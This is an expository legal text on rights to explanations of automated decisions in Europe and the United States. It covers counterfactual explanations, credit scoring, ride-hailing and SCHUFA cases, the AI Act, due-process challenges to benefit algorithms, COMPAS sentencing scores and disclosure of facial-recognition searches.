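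### Explaining by changing the data

Wachter and Mittelstadt doubted that the law required explanations of individual decisions, but thought companies should give them anyway. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written with Russell, they recommended counterfactual explanations, which a company can give without revealing how its model works. The Court suggested something similar in CK's case: for profiling like hers, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

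Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell express the search for the smallest sufficient change as a formula. If *x* is the applicant's data, *f* the scoring model and *y′* the required score, the program looks for altered data *x′* that solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term penalizes altered data that miss the required score. Raising λ increases the penalty until only data that reach the score, or come very close, remain candidates. The last term, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The program picks the alteration with the smallest *d* among those that reach the score.

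Suppose a lender gives every applicant 580 points, adds 10 for each year at the current address and subtracts 60 for each unpaid bill. The pass mark is 600. An applicant with two years at her address and one unpaid bill has 580 + 20 − 60 = 540 points and is refused. She would have reached 600 without the unpaid bill, or with eight years at her address (580 + 80 − 60). Both explanations are true, and the lender has to decide whether one fewer unpaid bill or six more years at the address is the smaller change.

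The three authors suggest dividing each change by how much the factor typically varies between people. They measure this by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values and the median value. Suppose the deviation for unpaid bills is 1 everywhere, while the deviation for years at an address is 2 in a university town, where people move often, and 8 in a village, where they rarely do.

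| Change | New score | Size of change in the town | Size of change in the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unpaid bill fewer | 600 | **1** | 1 |
| Six more years at the address | 600 | 3 | **0.75** |

For the same applicant and scoring formula, the program will report the unpaid bill if the lender uses data from the town, but the time at her address if it uses data from the village. The method also fails if more than half of the people in the data have no unpaid bills, as is likely, because the median absolute deviation for bills is then zero and the program cannot divide by it. The developer has to substitute another number, which may determine which explanation the applicant gets.

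Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan identify several such hidden choices in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). One is to assume that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. The applicant can pay her bill, but the credit bureau may keep the missed payment on file, so her data might not change as the explanation implies. An explanation may also cite something she cannot change this year, such as not having lived at her address for eight years.

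An action can also have effects that the explanation leaves out. If she pays the bill and then moves to be nearer a new job, she loses her 20 points for time at the address and has 580. The lender will refuse her again even though she did what the explanation suggested. The advice also depends on the lender keeping the same rules. If it raises the pass mark to 610 while she is saving up to pay the bill, her 600 points will not be enough.

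Barocas and colleagues also point out that whoever chooses among the true explanations has a lot of power over the person who receives one. A lender could pick the change that brings it the most business or draws the least criticism. To pick the change most useful to the applicant, it would have to know what she can afford and whether she plans to move, and many people would rather not tell a lender that. If the model uses only two factors, the lender can avoid the problem by reporting both changes, but a model with hundreds of factors may offer thousands of changes, so someone has to choose which to report.

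A company that sends only one counterfactual is probably taking a legal risk. The Court only said that the Vienna court "could" find this kind of information sufficient, and it also required that the person be able to understand which of her data the system used. A lender could truthfully tell her, "You would have passed with one unpaid bill fewer," without disclosing that it had also deducted points for her postcode.

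A better answer would take four sentences: "We used two facts about you, your two years at your address and one unpaid bill. Everyone starts with 580 points, gains 10 for each year at their address and loses 60 for each unpaid bill. You had 540 points and needed 600. You would have passed without the unpaid bill, or with eight years at your address." The applicant could check the sum and notice if the bill was not hers. A company that uses a machine-learned model cannot give such an exact explanation. It will probably have to estimate how much each fact mattered, for example with Shapley values, and the Court did not say how accurate such an estimate must be.

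### When the company claims a trade secret

An Austrian statute supported Dun & Bradstreet's claim to a trade secret, because it excluded access "as a rule" where access would compromise one. The European Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot fix in advance how every conflict between access and secrecy will turn out. Someone has to weigh the interests in each case, and the Court set out how:

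1. The company claims that part of the explanation contains a trade secret or other people's personal data.
2. It gives that part to the data protection authority or the court, which can read it without passing it on to the person who asked.
3. The authority or court weighs the person's interest in understanding and contesting the decision against the company's interest in secrecy or other people's privacy.
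4. It decides how much the person may see. The outcome should not be that she gets no information at all.

This procedure seems a reasonable compromise, mainly because the company no longer decides whether its secret is worth protecting. The authority's staff have a legal duty of confidentiality, so a company would struggle to show that disclosing its method to them would do much harm. Colorado's law is weaker because it lets developers withhold trade secrets without such a review.

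The European procedure also gives the affected person less access than a US protective order, which can let her own expert examine confidential material. CK may have to rely on an official to examine it for her. The official may lack the skill, since the Vienna court needed an outside expert just to determine what the company ought to provide. The procedure also depends on someone bringing a complaint, so a company that sends a vague but friendly reply and never mentions a trade secret may never have to show anything to anyone. CK was unusually persistent, yet the European Court's judgment sent her case back to Vienna for another decision more than five years after a court first ruled in her favour.

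### Drivers against Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered companies to explain automated decisions in two cases against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts because it suspected them of fraud. It said its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court was not convinced that the review was much more than symbolic. The court therefore treated the closures as automated decisions and held that the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

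The court also found that other systems at the two companies made significant automated decisions, including one that gave Ola's drivers a fraud probability score. It did not accept that trade secrets justified leaving drivers without a useful explanation. A driver accused of fraud has a particularly strong claim to one, because "we detected irregular activity" gives him nothing to rebut. If he learns that the system flagged him for repeatedly taking long detours, he can produce evidence of a closed road. Uber could still withhold the exact number of detours that triggers an alert, which would limit how much the explanation helped drivers who really were cheating.

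The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over similar conduct. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, summarised the decision in October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began when 171 French drivers complained about incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the authority, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine. The authority did not fine Uber for bad answers to individual requests, but penalties of this size give companies good reason to find out which of their decisions are automated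 before a driver asks.

Drivers should also benefit from the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which gave member states until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. It entitles people who work through platforms to an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, and to written reasons when a platform suspends or closes their account, so they do not have to show that the human review was only symbolic.

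### Borrowers against SCHUFA

In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 October 2026 in four cases about how much the credit bureau SCHUFA must explain. The four claimants had received much more information than CK. In 2023 SCHUFA sent each of them the data it held on them, a general "base score", and a table of the scores it had sent to businesses about them over the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data, including past defaults, recent credit applications and the length of their credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at these ratings and combined them into a score.

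A Dresden court had ruled at least partly in the claimants' favour in October 2025. The Federal Court of Justice set those rulings aside and told the Dresden court to hear the cases again. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reported the outcome under a headline that called it a decision in favour of the data collectors. SCHUFA did win all four appeals, and for now it does not have to give the claimants anything more (Hesse, 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*).

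The written reasons favour borrowers much more than the outcome does. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that if a business really based its decision on the score, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. This is a considerable change. As recently as April 2025, the Bayreuth regional court noted that case law going back to a 2014 Federal Court of Justice judgment treated the algorithms and data weighting as trade secrets (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

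The claimants' main difficulty is now proof. A borrower has to establish that the bank's decision depended on the score, but she usually knows only that the bank refused her. The Federal Court of Justice named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers on this point, and Hesse describes the ruling as strengthening consumers' position on evidence. The ruling seems right in principle, since the bank and SCHUFA know how the bank uses the scores and the borrower does not. How much it helps consumers will depend on what proof the Dresden court accepts when it reviews the scores one by one. The claimants also have to rewrite two of their requests, which the judges found too vague.

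The judges also questioned whether the right covers the base score at all, because SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers. A business that does not receive the base score cannot have refused anyone because of it. This follows from tying the right to Article 22, but it is awkward for borrowers, because SCHUFA may not have to explain the score they are most likely to know.

### What the AI Act adds

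Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, but requires a different kind of explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for this right, as it notes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions under Article 22 | Decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, even if a person makes them |
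| Who must explain | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Type of software | Any automated processing | AI systems only |

Both rights apply only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Under Article 86, the person must also consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

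The recruiter who reads all 400 applications with the software's ranking beside her makes the decisions herself, so the GDPR probably gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an applicant could ask what part the ranking played. The employer might reply, "The software ranked you 212th. The recruiter read your application and rejected it because you don't have the driving licence the job requires." The employer can say this without knowing how the software works, and it may be more useful to the applicant than an account of the model. But if the recruiter relied mostly on the rank, "you ranked 212th" is hardly a meaningful explanation, and the employer may have to ask the developer for more information.

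Article 86 is also narrower than the GDPR in one way. The Act's preamble says that its definition of AI should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. If the lender's staff had chosen the points themselves, the 580-point formula would probably fall outside the Act, although the GDPR would cover it.

It is unclear when people can start to use the new right. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on listed high-risk systems but did not change Article 86, so the right has formally applied since its original date in August 2026. But the article that determines which systems are high-risk is among the postponed rules, so a deployer can argue that there is no high-risk system to explain yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which has not changed.

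Another provision of the 2026 regulation strengthens the deployer's argument. When a system reaches the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. New copies of an unchanged system are also exempt. On that reading, an employer that buys ranking software in 2029 might owe no explanation under Article 86 if the developer first sold the same version in 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A rejected applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and may have to wait longer if the employer's software was on the market before then.

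Two national courts have nevertheless asked the European Court of Justice about Article 86. In case C-806/24, which arose from a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer, a Sofia court asked, among other questions, whether it can order a company to hand over its source code and algorithm (Covington, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In case C-245/25, one question is whether a company satisfies the right if an expert has checked the AI's result using professional skill and experience (EU Law Radar). The reasoning in CK's case suggests that this should not be enough, because an expert's assurance that the result is right gives the person nothing to contest. Both cases were still pending in May 2026, when *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) argued that neither could succeed under Article 86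 yet.

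## Challenging an algorithm used by a government agency or a sentencing judge

Unlike CK in Europe, an American who loses a public benefit has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. She can instead argue that the agency denied her due process, which public bodies must provide even if no statute mentions software. *Goldberg v. Kelly* required a hearing before officials could stop welfare payments. Six years later, the Supreme Court decided that some benefits need less protection.

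### The three-factor test

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 when, in March 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health. It then decided that he was no longer disabled. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped, and lost. The test that courts still use comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which tells judges to weigh three things:

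1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of further safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost partly because disability decisions rested on doctors' written reports, which the justices thought fairly reliable, and partly because he would receive back pay if he won later.

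Suppose a state pays for a carer to visit Helen, who can't dress or use the toilet alone. A nurse used to set her care at 40 hours a week, but a program with a secret formula now sets it at 25. Her private interest is very strong, since without help she may have to move into an institution. Back pay would not make up for the meals and baths she missed, and she might not receive it. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers for Arkansas claimants, explains that people who sue a state over Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, generally can't recover the benefits they wrongly lost.

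The second factor is harder for her to argue because the secrecy also hides how often the program is wrong. But she can show where errors could enter. An assessor may have misjudged her needs or copied a score wrongly, or the formula may give too little weight to her illness. A copy of her assessment would expose the first two errors and cost little to provide. The formula would help with the third. The state's interest in saving money is a reason to limit care but a poor reason to keep the formula secret, so its best argument for secrecy is usually that a company owns the formula.

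### A spreadsheet in Idaho

Idaho sets a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who lives in the community instead of an institution. Its health department reduced many of these budgets in 2011. The complaint in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), alleged cuts of up to 42% without explanation. The department called its formula a trade secret, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the department later offered to show the residents its budget information if they promised to keep it confidential, but they refused.

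Judge Lynn Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes a secret algorithm that was a spreadsheet. An assessor ticked boxes about a person's needs, and the spreadsheet added or subtracted a sum for each answer. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 for her age and gained $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments.

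The sums were easy to follow, but the department had derived them from very poor data. It started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Another 643 had ID numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one gave a participant a budget of $24 million. In the end it used 733 records, about a fifth of the total. (Winmill put the loss at 66%, which fits only if one starts counting after the first 1,300 had gone.)

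The department argued that 733 records were enough, and that the average participant didn't spend the full budget. Winmill answered that hundreds of people could still have inadequate budgets even if the average budget was sufficient. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of people too little. Before the department abolished human reconsideration, 62% of reconsidered budgets went up. Nobody was testing the tool, and that is a terrible result even though it probably overstates the error rate for the whole programme, since people with bad budgets had the most reason to ask for reconsideration.

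Some errors could arise before the data reached the spreadsheet. Assessors filled in a published questionnaire, copied scores from many pages onto worksheets and added them up by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at their answers but not copy them or use them at a hearing, because the publisher feared losing sales. Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's possible loss, which a protective order could reduce.

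The judge gave the department 90 days to produce plans for letting people use the questionnaire in appeals, defining the vague "health and safety" standard for raising a budget, improving and regularly testing the tool, and finding a competent helper for everyone who appealed. Helpers matter because disclosure alone is of little use to people who can't read or understand it. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and one service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice.

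The parties settled, and the department chose a new assessment. Its publisher was selling the manual on its website but would not let participants see it "under any circumstances". In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused to let the state withhold the manual from people appealing against cuts. She suggested that an independent assessor with access to the manual might be an acceptable alternative. The publisher ended its relationship with Idaho.

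The department had meanwhile missed a June 2022 deadline for the new system. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held it in contempt for delaying without asking him for more time. He did not blame it for choosing a confidential tool, because nobody in the working group, including the plaintiffs' lawyers, had foreseen the problem when evaluating the options. In January 2026 the department was back to "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). While they wait, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs have protected their care, but after 14 years of litigation Idaho still has no sound formula. An agency could avoid much of this by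 settling what a supplier will disclose before signing the contract.

### Lost care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm in January 2016, much as in Helen's case. Almost half of the people in the programme lost hours of care, and the plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017, Justia) alleged an average cut of 43%. During the litigation, their lawyers discovered that the company implementing the tool had made a mistake that reduced some people's care (The Markup, 2020). Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) reports that the mistake was a failure to account for diabetes, and that a separate coding error affected people with cerebral palsy.

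The plaintiffs won on procedural grounds. In 2016, a federal judge found that the state had given recipients inadequate notice of the change, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The plaintiffs in *Ledgerwood* argued that the state had not properly notified the public before adopting the new rule. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017, and in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred its use until the department properly adopted a rule, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported.

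The department passed an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. Griffen held it in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two in April 2019. By then Arkansas had moved to another assessment tool. An agency can fix a failure to consult the public by consulting it, without correcting the algorithm's calculations. A later federal suit over notices and appeals survived the state's attempt to have it dismissed (Justia, *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie*, 2022). According to the lawyers' account, claims against individual officials gave them the leverage to secure a settlement of almost $500,000, along with better notices and a repaired appeals process.

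### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013 it began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud, including in claims up to six years old. Claimants alleged in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) that the program spread people's earnings evenly across a quarter and treated mismatches with their weekly reports as fraud, much like the Australian program that averaged yearly income. They also alleged that it sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated those who didn't reply as guilty of fraud.

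Its error rate is usually given as 93%, but sources disagree about what that is a percentage of. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Bridge Magazine refers to a review of more than 20,000, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it to findings that no human had reviewed. The last two are consistent with the state's admission that over 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false. On those numbers, 93% describes the fully automated accusations, and at least 40% of all the findings had been confirmed false at that time.

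Many people accused of fraud by Michigan's unemployment agency could not appeal in time because they didn't know about the accusation. State auditors found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). One lawsuit ended in a 2017 settlement, which a plaintiffs' lawyer expected to reverse fraud findings against over 35,000 people. In another, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that victims could claim money from the state, which then settled for $20 million. Not everyone falsely accused qualified, as Michigan Public (2022) noted. A judge gave the $20 million settlement final approval only in January 2024.

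### Scores that nobody could check

Houston's school district rated teachers with SAS software, which compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. The software divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher with a score of −3.98 and a standard error of 2 got −1.99, which counted as "below" average, while a score of −4.02 would have given −2.01, or "well below". The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

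SAS kept the method secret from the teachers and from the district, which never audited the results. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, and still failed to reproduce the scores. The district told teachers that it would not correct an individual teacher's score, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whose employer dismissed them after drug tests. They could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith reasoned that teachers, too, must be able to check evidence that could lead to their dismissal. He did not order SAS to reveal its secret algorithm. He wrote that if a public body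 cannot use a secret algorithm without violating due process, it must give up its policy of using the algorithm.

Smith's ruling let this claim go to trial but did not decide it. He rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. Nobody had shown that any teacher's score was wrong. In October 2017 the district still agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test, according to the union's press release, reproduced by Ravitch (2017). The union said no contractor was willing or able to meet that condition.

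The Hague District Court reached a similar result in February 2020 under European human rights law. The Dutch government's SyRI system linked benefits, tax, housing and other records to pick out people for fraud investigations. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. Nor did the government automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether it was fair. They held that its legal basis violated the right to respect for private life. The government did not appeal. As in Houston, secrecy prevented anyone from looking for errors in the system, and the challengers won without finding one.

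### Where the faults were

In Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan, where people did find out what had gone wrong, the causes were bad records, coding mistakes and crude rules. Finding them did not require an expert in machine learning. The sample is small and probably skewed, since a lawyer can recognise a missing diagnosis more easily than a badly chosen weight. Agencies in those years also mostly used simple programs. But a learned model depends on records too, so anyone challenging one would be wise to ask for the data before the source code.

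The successful challengers also had lawyers acting for a group. Tech Policy Press points out that when one person wins an appeal, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal too. Plaintiffs in collective cases can obtain the underlying documents, but these cases are expensive. By March 2016, the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees, which the state had to pay, and the case was far from over. Someone like Helen could not bring such a case over 15 hours of care without the support of a legal aid office or a civil liberties group.

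### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from their criminal record and questionnaire answers. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to prison. The developer, Northpointe, kept secret how the program weighted the factors.

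Loomis argued that he could not check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could verify the answers and public records that went into his COMPAS risk scores, and that he had seen the same report as the judge. The judge had also said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also could not treat the scores as the determining factor in whether a person could be supervised safely in the community.

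It also required written warnings in any report containing COMPAS scores. These must tell the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors
- the scores describe groups of offenders, not the individual
- some studies suggest that COMPAS may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

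A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* doubted that these warnings would make judges more sceptical. The warnings don't indicate how serious the problems are, so a judge can't tell from them how far to discount a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that her court had struggled to understand COMPAS.

The court's point that Loomis could check his answers is also weaker than it looks. Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes Glenn Rodríguez, whom New York's parole board refused to release despite an excellent record in prison. He found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment, but he could not show how much it had raised his score because the weights were secret. The Houston court held it against the school district that it knew no more about the formula than its teachers did, whereas in Wisconsin the judge's equal ignorance helped to defeat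 Loomis.

Judge Smith cited *Loomis* in the Houston case as a ruling on a "non-determinative factor". Houston's school district had also called its score only one factor, but Smith did not believe it, given the district's targets for removing low-scoring teachers. The distinction makes some sense when a judge has other evidence and uses it, but it is easy to abuse because a judge can write that a score made no difference and nobody can test whether that is true. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

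### Rules that build disclosure in

Under France's 2016 Digital Republic Act, an agency that relies on an algorithm to make a decision about an individual must say so explicitly in the decision, whether or not anyone sues. On request, the agency must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to the person's case. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the required statement has been void. The Constitutional Council added in 2018 that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control. A person in Helen's position would get nearly all the information she needs if she asked for it. The duty is less useful against a system like SyRI, because officials can argue that picking someone for investigation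 is not yet a decision.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019, and covers systems that support officials as well as those that replace them. A department must first assess the likely impact of its system, and must provide more notice, explanation and human involvement when the impact is higher. It must also check that its data are accurate and up to date, and tell people how to challenge a decision. If the software is proprietary, the department must keep the right to access and test it and to let outsiders audit it, rights that Idaho and Houston failed to secure from their suppliers. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line with the new requirements.

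In the United States, the budget office's memo M-25-21 of April 2025 governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them and, where appropriate, offer timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place. The memo replaced one from 2024 that expressly required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. The new minimum safeguards omit this requirement, which makes the chance to appeal less useful. The memo does not cover state and local bodies, which ran all the American systems in these cases.

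## Telling the accused that AI was used

Eric Loomis knew that software had assessed him because his sentencing report included his COMPAS scores, but a suspect identified by software may never learn that it was used. Police often use a program to identify someone, then collect other evidence and take only that evidence to court. In the United States, the accused then depends mainly on *Brady v. Maryland*, which requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the defence. The leading disputes over how this rule applies to investigative software concern facial recognition.

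### How a face search produces a suspect

An analyst starts with a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, and sometimes edits it. The software compares it with a database of mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from the web, and lists the people who look most similar. The analyst then decides which of them, if any, to pass on to detectives.

Lerer's *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* (2025), written for New Jersey's public defenders, explains that police generally run these systems without a minimum score. The software therefore returns a list of candidates even when the person in the picture is not in the database, and the analyst then has to reject all of them. If an analyst accepts 1% of wrong candidates, the chance of accepting at least one from a list of fifty is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

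### The Brady rule, step by step

A defendant who says that prosecutors broke the rule has to establish three things, which Goldberg (2021), in *You Can See My Face, Why Can’t I?*, applies to facial recognition:

1. The evidence was favourable, either because it suggests innocence or because it undermines a prosecution witness.
2. The state suppressed it, deliberately or by accident.
3. It was material. Since *United States v. Bagley* (1985), this has meant a reasonable probability that the result would have been different if the defence had seen it.

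The duty covers what the whole prosecution team knows, so a prosecutor must find out what the police have. Later rulings dropped the requirement that the accused ask for the evidence.

In practice, the defence still has to learn that something was withheld before it can complain. Brady's lawyer knew that Boblit had made statements and asked to see them, but a defendant whose arrest report says that police identified him "through investigative means" has no reason to ask whether they used software.

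Prosecutors may also fail to see that a search result helps the defence. If the defendant is at the top of a list of ten, the list looks like evidence against him, but it also names up to nine other people who resemble the culprit. A low score or a blurred probe image would also help the defence.

Error rates are harder to obtain because the developer often holds them and may not be part of the prosecution team. In a 2014 drink-driving case, a New Jersey appeals court held that the Brady duty did not extend to repair records held by the private company that maintained the breath-testing machines. The defendant had to subpoena the company himself, according to a later ruling, *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023).

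Materiality is the hardest requirement to apply. Judges could read Boblit's confession and consider what a jury would have made of it, but they cannot do the same with an untested program, whose error rate on blurred night-time pictures may not be recorded. To win a Brady claim, the defence must show that the evidence is material, and it needs access to the program to show that.

Some states avoid much of this difficulty with open-file discovery, which requires prosecutors to share most of what they have gathered. In New Jersey the material only has to be relevant, meaning that it tends to prove or disprove a fact of consequence. A prosecutor who is confident of a conviction might decide in good faith that a list of other candidates is immaterial under Brady, but would still have to hand it over. Courts can refuse requests that amount to haphazard attempts to find evidence. Open-file discovery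 also doesn't help a defendant if the police never recorded the search.

### Lynch and the photos he never saw

In September 2015 a man who called himself Midnight sold $50 worth of crack cocaine to two undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida. One of them secretly photographed him with a phone. A crime analyst looked for people who had been arrested at the address or who used that nickname, found nobody who resembled the man in the photo, and then tried a facial recognition program. The program listed Willie Allen Lynch first, with one star. The analyst did not know how many stars were possible or how the program worked. She sent the officers Lynch's photo and criminal record but none of the other candidates, and they identified him as Midnight.

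Lynch's lawyer learned about the search eight days before the trial, according to the ABA Journal. Lynch's only defence was that the officers had the wrong man, and he asked for the photos of the other candidates. The trial judge refused, and Lynch received eight years in prison.

A Florida appeals court upheld the conviction in *Lynch v. State* (2018). It found that Lynch had not met the materiality test, for three reasons. He could not show that the other candidates looked like him. His lawyer had chosen not to call the analyst, whose testimony would have supported the officers. And the jurors had compared the officers' photo with Lynch himself.

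The jury's comparison is the best of these reasons, but it is weaker than it sounds. According to Goldberg, the photo was blurry and showed the man from the side. Jurors who saw only Lynch could judge whether he resembled it, but not whether someone else on the list resembled it more. As Goldberg argues, the court's point about the other candidates is circular, because the state had the photos and would not let Lynch see them. The judges could have ordered the state to produce the photos and looked at them in private. Florida's Supreme Court declined to hear the case for lack of jurisdiction.

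### Arteaga and the thirteen items

In November 2019 a man stole $8,950 from a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with his gun. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department (NYPD). A detective there picked a different still, searched the NYPD's databases and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees, one of whom had not been there during the robbery, then chose his photo from sets of six.

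Arteaga's lawyer asked for thirteen items, which fall into six groups:

| Kind of information | What the lawyer asked for | What the defence could check |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Name, maker, version and year (item 1) | Whether this product has a good record |
| Its inner workings | Source code; the facial measurements it uses and their weights (2, 3) | Faults in the design or the code |
| Its accuracy | Error rates and how someone calculated them; results in federal tests (4, 5) | How often it is wrong, and on what kind of picture |
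| The search | Original and edited probe images; the matched photo; the scores and their scale; the list of candidates (6–10) | Whether editing affected the result, and who else it found |
| The database | Size, sources, age of photos, access and privacy rules (11) | Who could have come up at all |
| The analyst | Report and notes; name and training (12, 13) | Why the analyst chose this candidate |

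The prosecution supplied the matched photo and the first ten candidates for each probe image, with their scores. The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the rest. She reasoned that the NYPD was outside the prosecutor's control, and that the search had only given police another photo to show witnesses. The witnesses' identifications were the grounds for the arrest.

This reasoning treats the identifications as independent of the software, but face searches are designed to find people who look like the culprit. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 75% of the time when his photo is in the set, and pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time. A pick is then 15 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. If software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, witnesses might pick an innocent one 25% of the time, and a pick would be only three times as likely if he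 were guilty. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect is not in much doubt. A jury that doesn't know about the search will give the identification too much weight.

The appeals court reversed the decision in June 2023 and ordered prosecutors to provide the other eleven items. It pointed out that a set of photos built around a mistaken match leaves the witness "with no actual perpetrator to choose." It was not convinced that the NYPD was outside the prosecution team, because the NYPD had run the search at New Jersey's request and had already supplied some of the results. Prosecutors also argued that calling the material favourable was speculative. The judges answered that nobody could tell before seeing it, so it had to be produced. This largely removes the circularity in Lynch's case. The court did, however, let the prosecution keep using the two identifications against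 Arteaga.

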